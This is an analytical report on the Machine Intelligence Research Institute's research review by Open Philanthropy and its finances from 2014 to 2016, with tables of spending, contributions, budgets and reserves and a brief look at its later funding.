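Reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, although one praised Fallenstein and Kumar's proof, and opinions on Kosoy's draft varied widely. Open Philanthropy compared the combined output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. It also doubted that the agenda would do much to reduce the risks of advanced AI, though it was less confident about this than about its assessment of MIRI's progress. Its advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Christiano, who had thought about these problems the longest, was the most optimistic of the advisers, but he had also worked with MIRI on earlier papers.

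Some of Open Philanthropy's reservations concerned MIRI as an organisation. It thought that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem MIRI wanted them to take seriously. It also worried that MIRI had little contact with academia and, apart from Taylor, very little practical experience of machine learning. This seems to overlook LaVictoire's work in industry, but within a year both Taylor and LaVictoire had left.

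Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite its doubts about MIRI's research. It was unsure of its own assessment, because few people were clearly qualified to judge the research, and it thought MIRI attracted thoughtful people to a neglected field. It also gave MIRI credit for having described in depth, as early as 2001, the problem of giving AI the right values, and it wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time they had put into the review. It had considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers, enough to reach a team of ten, so its doubts also slowed MIRI's growth.

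Before the review, MIRI predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they would need far more discussion with its researchers than they had time for. If MIRI was right, their reaction is weak evidence against the work. But then the independent review that MIRI had set as a goal could never have told donors much about the quality of its research, at least in this form. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the prediction but saw no compelling alternative to its existing methods.

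Soares responded to the reviews in written comments, which MIRI drafted after Open Philanthropy had decided on the grant. In March 2017 MIRI told its supporters that the reviews had been "generally quite critical". It hoped to make its case better in further discussions, and expected the two organisations to move closer to agreement on which problems deserved the most attention. By then MIRI had published logical induction, which it considered possibly its most significant technical result so far. Garrabrant had led that work. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) records a further award to MIRI of $3,750,000 in October 2017, this time spread over three years.

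## What did MIRI spend, and did it keep to its plans?

MIRI spent $1,652,563 in 2015, 74% more than in 2014. Fundraising was strong, but revenue of $1,659,357 exceeded spending by only $6,794.

Bourgon left spending to an independent accountant's report. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists that report as a review, which is a lighter check than an audit. In a review, the accountant questions staff and looks for figures that seem wrong, but does not normally test the records behind them. MIRI needed an audit from 2016 on, because California requires charities that raise more than $2 million in a year to have one.

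MIRI itemized its spending in its Form 990, the yearly return that US charities file with the tax authority and make public. Bourgon signed the 2015 return on 14 November 2016, more than three months after publishing the review.

### Where the money went

The figures below come from MIRI's returns for 2014 and 2015, which the website Civic Intelligence sets out line by line.

| Item | 2014 | 2015 |
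|---|---|---|
| Pay, benefits and payroll taxes | $496,830 | $730,162 |
| Conferences and meetings | $21,066 | $309,926 |
| Legal fees | $107,971 | $171,459 |
| Rent and other costs of premises | $70,723 | $69,204 |
| Office expenses | $40,136 | $53,066 |
| Travel | $9,694 | $36,191 |
| Information technology | $10,912 | $20,420 |
| Grants to other organisations | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Other outside services and remaining costs | $170,455 | $242,135 |
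| **Total** | **$947,787** | **$1,652,563** |

Conferences and meetings account for about 40% of the increase. MIRI did not break this sum down by event, but it ran one research workshop in 2014, compared with six workshops and the fellows programme in the summer of 2015, so part of the increase probably came from its early decision to expand.

MIRI's spending on pay rose by 47% in 2015. It employed 13 people at some point in the year, up from eight the year before. The four new research fellows joined between March and December and worked only about 20 months in total that year, so most of their yearly cost did not appear until 2016. Yudkowsky was the only employee who earned more than $100,000, receiving $124,858 including benefits. Soares received $72,875.

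MIRI spent well over twice as much on legal fees as on its premises. It gave no reason for the fees in the return, and Bourgon does not mention them. MIRI had also paid more than $100,000 in legal fees in 2014. It did not identify who received $201,956 for other outside services, the largest part of the table's last row. The $20,000 grant in 2015 went to the University of California for research by MIRI's adviser Stuart Russell.

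Charities must also divide their spending by purpose. MIRI put $979,878 (59%) under programmes, $655,501 (40%) under management and $17,184 (1%) under fundraising. In 2014, 44% went to programmes and 51% to management.

Much of the 40% management share, which looks high for a research institute, reflects how MIRI assigned its costs. It charged all the legal fees to management, along with nearly all the rent and $49,640 in staff benefits, although researchers also used the offices and presumably received benefits.

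The fundraising figure, by contrast, is probably too low. It is about one cent per dollar raised, in a year when MIRI ran two drives and published a long series of posts for one of them. Fundraising costs were $48,521 in 2014 and $69,133 in 2016, when MIRI hired a development specialist.

### Why the totals for 2015 differ

In January 2016 MIRI reported taking in about $1.3 million in grants and contributions in 2015. Six months later, Bourgon put the total at $1,584,109. Almost all of the difference comes from donations made outside the two fundraisers.

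| Source | January 2016 | July 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Summer and winter fundraisers | $981,000 | $960,000 |
| FLI grants | $170,000 | $167,000 |
| Other donations | $150,000 | $457,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,301,000** | **$1,584,000** |

The two totals probably differ because MIRI's January figure was a quick count of money received, while Bourgon's included an anonymous gift that had been promised but not yet paid. The balance sheet in MIRI's return lists $219,000 in pledges and grants not yet received at the end of 2015, and none a year earlier. That is exactly the size of the anonymous gift Bourgon mentions. Accrual accounting counts such a gift once the donor has promised it, whereas cash accounting counts it only when the money arrives.

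The pledge would explain about three-quarters of the $283,000 gap. The remaining $64,000 may be other late entries, since people and organisations owed MIRI a further $122,740 at the end of the year.

The donor seems to have been slow to pay. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2016 lists the same $219,000 as still outstanding at the end of that year. The delay does not make the 2015 total wrong, but without the pledge MIRI would have reported a deficit of about $212,000 instead of a small surplus.

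MIRI had adopted accrual accounting in 2014. Such a change can leave out income that belongs to an earlier year under the new method but was not counted then because it had not been received, so the tax authority requires an adjustment. MIRI's adjustment was $663,840, which it had to spread over four years at $165,960 a year.

This adjustment makes the balance sheet harder to read. MIRI listed the part it had yet to count, $331,920 at the end of 2015, as "deferred revenue" among its liabilities, although it does not appear to have owed this money to anyone. Each year it moved another $165,960 into its net assets. Net assets rose by $70,719 in 2015, but without the adjustment they would have fallen by about $95,000, mainly because MIRI's investments lost $106,310 in value.

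The change of method probably also explains why there are two official figures for contributions in 2013. ProPublica gives $1,329,419 from the return for that year, which MIRI prepared under cash accounting. But a table of the previous five years' contributions in the return for 2015 gives $1,617,844. Such a table has to use one method throughout, so the larger figure is most likely a restatement under accrual accounting. MIRI did not explain the difference.

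Whether 2015 was a record year for contributions depends on which figure for 2013 one uses. The 2015 total was 19% higher than the original figure but 2% lower than the restated one. In March 2015, MIRI described its 2014 total of $1,237,557 as "slightly less" than that of 2013, which fits the original figure much better. Bourgon claimed a record only for the summer fundraiser. The restated figure is the fairer comparison because it appears to follow the same rules as the 2015 total. On that basis, MIRI raised slightly more in 2013 than in 2015, largely because of McCaleb's gift.

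### Did MIRI have a year's money in hand?

In December 2015 MIRI told donors that it would have a twelve-month runway on 1 January. According to its return, MIRI had net assets of $2,256,838 at the end of the year, but donors had reserved $426,798 of this for particular purposes or later periods. That left $1,830,040 for MIRI to spend as it chose, which would have lasted almost exactly twelve months at its planned rate of $1,825,000 a year.

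The method is too rough to expect such a close match. If the $1,830,040 included the unpaid pledge, MIRI had only enough money for about ten and a half months. But the $331,920 in deferred revenue was probably not a real debt, and leaving it out of the liabilities could add about two months. These two corrections roughly cancel out, so the claim seems fair.

The same calculation helps explain why MIRI expected only about a year of runway in July 2015, despite its large net assets. Only $1,504,553 of what it held at the end of 2014 was unrestricted, enough for about eleven months at its 2015 rate of spending.

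### The budget for 2016

MIRI does not appear to have published a budget for 2015 in advance. In the summer fundraiser, it described its lowest target in terms of runway and new researchers, without giving a yearly sum. In September 2016, MIRI (2016) put its budget at $1.65 million for 2015 and $950,000 for 2014, but these figures match what it had spent and are probably rounded spending totals. They therefore don't show whether MIRI spent more or less in 2015 than it had intended.

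For 2016 there was a plan. During the winter fundraiser, MIRI published this budget:

| Item | Planned spending |
|---|---|
| Current research staff and contracted researchers | $700,000 |
| New research staff | $150,000 |
| Administrative staff, including Soares | $475,000 |
| Workshops, retreats and other research events | $250,000 |
| Rent and other costs of doing business | $250,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,825,000** |

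MIRI told donors that it had generally raised and spent about $1 million a year in the past, and that it could now "scale up significantly". The description of past years was accurate, but most of the increase had already happened. The new budget was only 10% higher than MIRI's 2015 spending.

MIRI also seems to have expected its legal costs to fall. Rent was to take slightly more than $100,000 of the $250,000 for doing business, leaving less than $150,000 for everything else in that category. Legal fees alone exceeded that amount in 2015.

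MIRI spent $1,764,736 in 2016, about $60,000 (3%) less than planned. In September it had forecast about $1.75 million, explaining that it was taking on fewer new researchers than expected. The true difference was probably larger, because the budget left out AI Impacts, while the return should cover all the money MIRI handled. Funders had earmarked $80,480 for AI Impacts in 2015. If the project cost about the same in 2016, MIRI spent nearly 8% less than planned on its own work.

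Total spending rose by only 7% between 2015 and 2016, but pay and benefits grew by 51%, to $1,101,325, as the fellows hired during 2015 drew salaries for a full year. All other spending fell by more than a quarter. More of MIRI's spending therefore went on salaries that it had to pay every year, and less on costs that it could cut at short notice, such as workshops.

Comparing the budget with the return item by item is harder. MIRI had planned to spend $1,325,000 on people, about $224,000 more than the pay recorded in the return. The budgeted amount included contracted researchers, but the return's pay figure covers only employees, so some of the planned spending probably appears in the return as fees.

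The share of spending that MIRI assigned to management also fell, from 40% to 25%, while the share assigned to programmes rose to 71%. A different accounting firm prepared the 2016 return, so part of this shift may come from a different way of dividing the costs.

### The aim of $2 million a year

MIRI needed more income to support its larger budget, and in January 2016 it aimed to be consistently taking in close to $2 million a year by the middle of 2017. At the time, the new budget appeared to exceed contributions by about $525,000, based on an early total of $1.3 million. Bourgon's later total reduced that gap by more than half.

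MIRI passed the mark early, raising $2,285,200 in 2016, 44% more than in 2015. In March 2017 MIRI called this a "preliminary fulfillment" of its goal, assuming it could keep up that level of funding. The caution was sensible, because a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy and a $300,000 donation from Blake Borgeson, who later joined the board, made up more than a third of the total. Without them, MIRI would have raised about $1,485,000, less than in 2015 and less than it spent in 2016.

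MIRI's support also seemed to be getting steadier. MIRI calculated that it had retained 89% of its 2015 donors' giving, compared with an average of 46% across a sample of US charities. It raised about $430,000 in December 2016 without a winter fundraiser, more than in either of the two previous Decembers, when it had run one.

MIRI expected about $100,000 from FLI grants in 2016 but recorded $83,309. This explains why FLI's total on MIRI's list of lifetime donations is low. The total exactly matches the sums recorded in 2015 and 2016, so the list appears to leave out the last instalment of the main grant, which MIRI still expected to receive in 2017.

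MIRI ended 2016 with a surplus of $594,116 and net assets of $3,103,359. Contributions reached $5,846,451 in 2017, which settled the question of income at least for a time. Spending that year was $2,123,167, within the $2 million to $2.2 million that MIRI had forecast in September 2016. Its budgets from this period were more reliable than its hiring forecasts.

MIRI now spends far more than it did in 2015 and draws on its reserves to do so. Its *Independent Auditors’ Report for 2025*, completed in July 2026, shows spending of $7,655,642, more than four and a half times the 2015 figure. Donations and grants came to $2,289,956, only 45% more than in 2015, and investments brought in another $1,788,151. MIRI has also shifted its spending towards outreach, which received more than twice as much as research in 2025 but less than a tenth as much in 2016. Much of the money it is using probably dates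 from 2021, when contributions reached $25.8 million. At the end of 2025 it still had $12,174,552 in unrestricted net assets, enough for about nineteen months at that year's rate of spending. In 2026 an anonymous cryptocurrency investor became its newest donor of $500,000 or more.
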